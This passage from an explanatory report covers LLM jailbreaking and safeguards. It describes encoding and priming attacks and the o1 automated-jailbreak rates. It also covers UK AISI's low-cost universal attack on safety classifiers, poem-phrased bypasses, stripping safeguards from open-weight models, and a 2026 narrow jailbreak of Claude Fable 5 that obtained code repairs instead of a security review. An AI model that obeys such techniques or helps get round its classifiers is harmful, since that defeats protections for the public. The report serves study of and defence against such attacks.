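- Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it by 10 points and blocked no harmless requests, but tripled the cost of running the system.

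The last result surprised the researchers because that filter was as capable as the model it was protecting. They discounted the Haiku filter's success because it blocked nearly everything. But the harmless requests in this test were also in the invented encodings, so the 96% figure does not show how often the filter would block ordinary English. Very few customers need to talk to a chatbot in a made-up code, so a developer might be happy to block all such conversations.

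All three filters were also general-purpose chat models instructed to look for harmful content, not classifiers trained to detect it. Tang said on the podcast that the encoding attacks worked against "entire systems" with filters on their inputs and outputs. The paper supports this claim for the GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet versions of a system that Haize Labs assembled itself. That system is a much easier target than a product whose developer has built its filters to stop jailbreaks.

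## How did developers and researchers respond, and how well do safeguards hold now?

Meta appears not to have responded to Haize Labs' Llama 3 jailbreak, while Anthropic and OpenAI hired the company to attack their models. Developers have since built safeguard classifiers to stop jailbreaks. The best of these take much more skill and effort to break than earlier safeguards did, but testers still break them. In June 2026 the US government restricted a leading model because a jailbreak had been found, though the jailbreak seems to have given attackers almost nothing new.

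### What the developers did

The Decoder's article on the Llama 3 release includes no comment from Meta, but it mentions Meta's general argument that open release lets a large community quickly find and fix such flaws.

Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's adversarial robustness lead, called working with Haize Labs "extremely valuable" and said the results helped Anthropic quickly improve its models' behaviour. However, the remark is a testimonial on Haize Labs' sales page (Haize Labs, 2025), and Sharma did not say which models changed or how.

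OpenAI's dealings with Haize Labs are the best documented, because both companies publicly described the testing of o1 when the model came out in September 2024.

### The o1 tests

OpenAI (2024) wrote in its o1 system card, the safety report released with the model, that outside testers had access to successive versions from early August to mid-September. Haize Labs had access for about a month. Tang told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's staff answered messages within minutes and that the model was clearly changing as new versions arrived.

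Tang said Haize Labs had "no idea" what OpenAI did with its findings on o1. OpenAI might have trained the model on them or used them only as a final test, so Haize Labs couldn't say whether its work had made o1 safer. OpenAI stated in the model's credits that taking part in red-teaming did not mean endorsing its release plans.

The system card shows how much the result depended on the kind of test. The table gives the share of cases in which each model avoided a harmful answer.

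| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 99% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Harder harmful requests | 71.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Automated jailbreaks | not reported | 44% | 15% |

In the automated tests, outside organisations used a program to rework refused requests until the model answered. The attacks succeeded 56% of the time on o1-preview and 85% on o1-mini. OpenAI did not report the number of requests or attempts, or which organisation obtained these rates, so they may not be Haize Labs' own.

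The contrast with the first two rows is still informative because those tests use a fixed list of requests, while an automated attack responds to each refusal by trying something else. A developer can train a model to handle requests like those on the list almost perfectly.

OpenAI also had people write jailbreaks, mostly against early versions of o1, and then ran the same jailbreaks on the later o1-preview, which generally resisted them better. This is progress against those attacks, but the people who wrote them could not adapt them to the new version, as a real attacker would. OpenAI concluded that robustness to jailbreaks "remains a challenge", but added that stronger models can increasingly be made to resist them.

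Labenz asked the Haize Labs team how hard it would be for an amateur to get something like a drug recipe out of current models. One of Tang's colleagues said it would be "fairly difficult", because the models had begun to refuse more intelligently, but "not impossible". Tang thought amateurs still had a good chance, since many people who post jailbreaks online get quite far after thinking for five or ten minutes. By the day of the interview, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny had already published a jailbreak of o1, within hours of getting access.

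Labenz wondered how that could happen when OpenAI could have trained the model on Pliny's earlier attacks. A member of the team replied that training a model to refuse a few known prompts would not protect it from new ones, because the number of possible texts is astronomically large. The team member guessed that OpenAI preferred a more general defence, such as teaching o1 to reason about safety before it answers.

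Another tester argued that "being jailbroken is not binary". A model may be easy to jailbreak for one task and very hard for another. If a developer makes a dangerous task ten times harder to unlock and the jailbroken model ten times less useful for it, the risk falls even though a jailbreak still exists. Pliny's success within hours is therefore compatible with OpenAI's reports of improvement.

### Objections to the demonstrations

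Haize Labs sold a fix for the problem it publicized. The page with Sharma's endorsement lists one product that attacks a customer's AI system and another, called Robustify, that strengthens it.

Most people who measure jailbreaks have a stake in the results, however. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who often comments on the subject, also runs Gray Swan AI, which sells protection for AI systems. Developers have an even larger stake in the tests they run on their own models. But the British government's institute, which has no such product to sell, also found that leading models were easy to break in 2024.

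The conflict of interest matters more for which results the public saw, since Haize Labs had a strong incentive to publish its most striking successes. This is less of a concern for the encoding paper, which reports attack success rates for every model tested.

Publishing attacks may also help attackers. This was a minor concern with Llama 3, since priming was already publicly known. For its June 2024 launch, Haize Labs kept its search programs private, which limited the danger but also kept outsiders from checking its claims.

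UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* explains the general idea of its attack but withholds some details of the algorithm and all the code and attack text. The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack before publication. Secrecy can also delay fixes. According to Metz and Hsu, in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, some people hoard the jailbreaks they discover so they can use them before companies fix the flaws.

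Finally, a model that breaks a rule has not necessarily given anyone real help with serious harm. OpenAI's tests of o1 support this objection. The company had security specialists write requests for help in planning real attacks, and o1 either refused the most serious ones or gave answers too weak to be of much use. Tang replied that a subtle failure can matter more than a flagrant one, because filters easily catch the flagrant ones. A chatbot that leaks private details is also a problem for the business using it, even if nobody builds a weapon.

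The objection has also weakened as models have improved. Llama 3 could repeat what was on the internet, but some 2026 models can find software flaws that most specialists would miss. Metz and Hsu report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies.

### How safeguard classifiers work

Haize Labs used ordinary chat models as filters in its 2024 tests, whereas Anthropic trains classifiers specifically for filtering. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. They use it to generate artificial examples of both kinds and train the classifier on them. When a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and train again.

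According to Anthropic's paper, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the output classifier checks the text at every token and can stop a harmful answer that the model has already started. This addresses the weakness that priming exploits.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by these classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats in a week. Four teams shared $55,000 for finding universal or near-universal jailbreaks, or several working ones. UK AISI reports one fully successful jailbreak in over 3,700 hours of human attacks on the classifiers. The lower count probably reflects a stricter standard, since HackerOne's total includes near misses.

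The model resisted jailbreaks far better with classifiers in the contest than it did without them against Haize Labs' encoding attack, but the two tests involved different subjects. The classifiers guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Haize Labs' requests covered many kinds of misuse.

In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that gets one answer leaves most of the work undone. The plan adds a second layer of slower, more powerful classifiers that look for signs of jailbreaking afterward.

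### What it takes to break them

UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested over two years, though some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. Its automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

The attack cost little, roughly $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, but it required a lot of skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. It also took 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, from accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who set off the filter that often would probably be banned long before succeeding.

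The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of relying on a filter that checks one conversation at a time. Anthropic and OpenAI have added defences against this attack.

Safeguards are much weaker outside the few subjects that developers consider catastrophic. Metz and Hsu describe a 2025 study in which Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their misinformation prompts worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google's and OpenAI's models succeeded. Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 systems by writing their requests as poems. Fredrikson told Metz and Hsu that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

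An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude has many layers of protection and that bypassing one does not bypass the others. This is a reasonable answer for a closed model, where the company can monitor and ban accounts, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security firm Alice, said that removing safeguards from open-weight models had been very complicated a year earlier, but people could now do it from a phone.

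### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, including classifiers for cyber attacks. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both versions off for all customers.

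The cause was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read their report and described it to the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). The researchers worked with code that contained publicly known flaws or flaws they had planted. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers turned the results into test scripts through a series of manual steps. They reported no new flaws in real software.

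Anthropic called this jailbreak narrow, not universal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, the whole industry would have to stop releasing models.

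Moussouris agreed that the government had overreacted. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Moussouris said the response "seems way out of line" with the report because people who defend computer systems ask for this kind of help. Moussouris also said that blocking the technique would make the model worse at finding and testing bugs. Anthropic had given the report to Moussouris, who said the company was not paying for the assessment.

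David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a different account, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had identified the jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government acted reluctantly.

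Officials had reason to be cautious. Fable and Mythos were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept Mythos's abilities from the public, and a partner had got past part of them within days. Officials could not immediately know whether the same method could produce anything worse, though Anthropic's later tests indicate that it could not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with Moussouris's reading of the report.

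Politics may also have played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The government allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks promptly.

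Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted. A 99% block rate also does not by itself stop an attacker who keeps retrying. Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and it relies on monitoring to catch persistent attackers.

### Rating a jailbreak by its consequences

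The dispute exposed the lack of any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber attacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors consider four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models
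- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 and the assessment stops. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score 0. Assessors can raise a score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

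Both sides of the older argument about public demonstrations can find support in the scale. As critics of the demonstrations had said, a broken rule counts for little unless it gives an attacker a new ability. If a jailbreak does give one, publishing it raises its score. A technique that anyone can look up gets the highest mark for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted tester keeps confidential can get zero.

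A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what attackers could already do without it, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Releasing a more capable model without safeguards would similarly lower the ratings of other models' jailbreaks, even though attackers would be better off.
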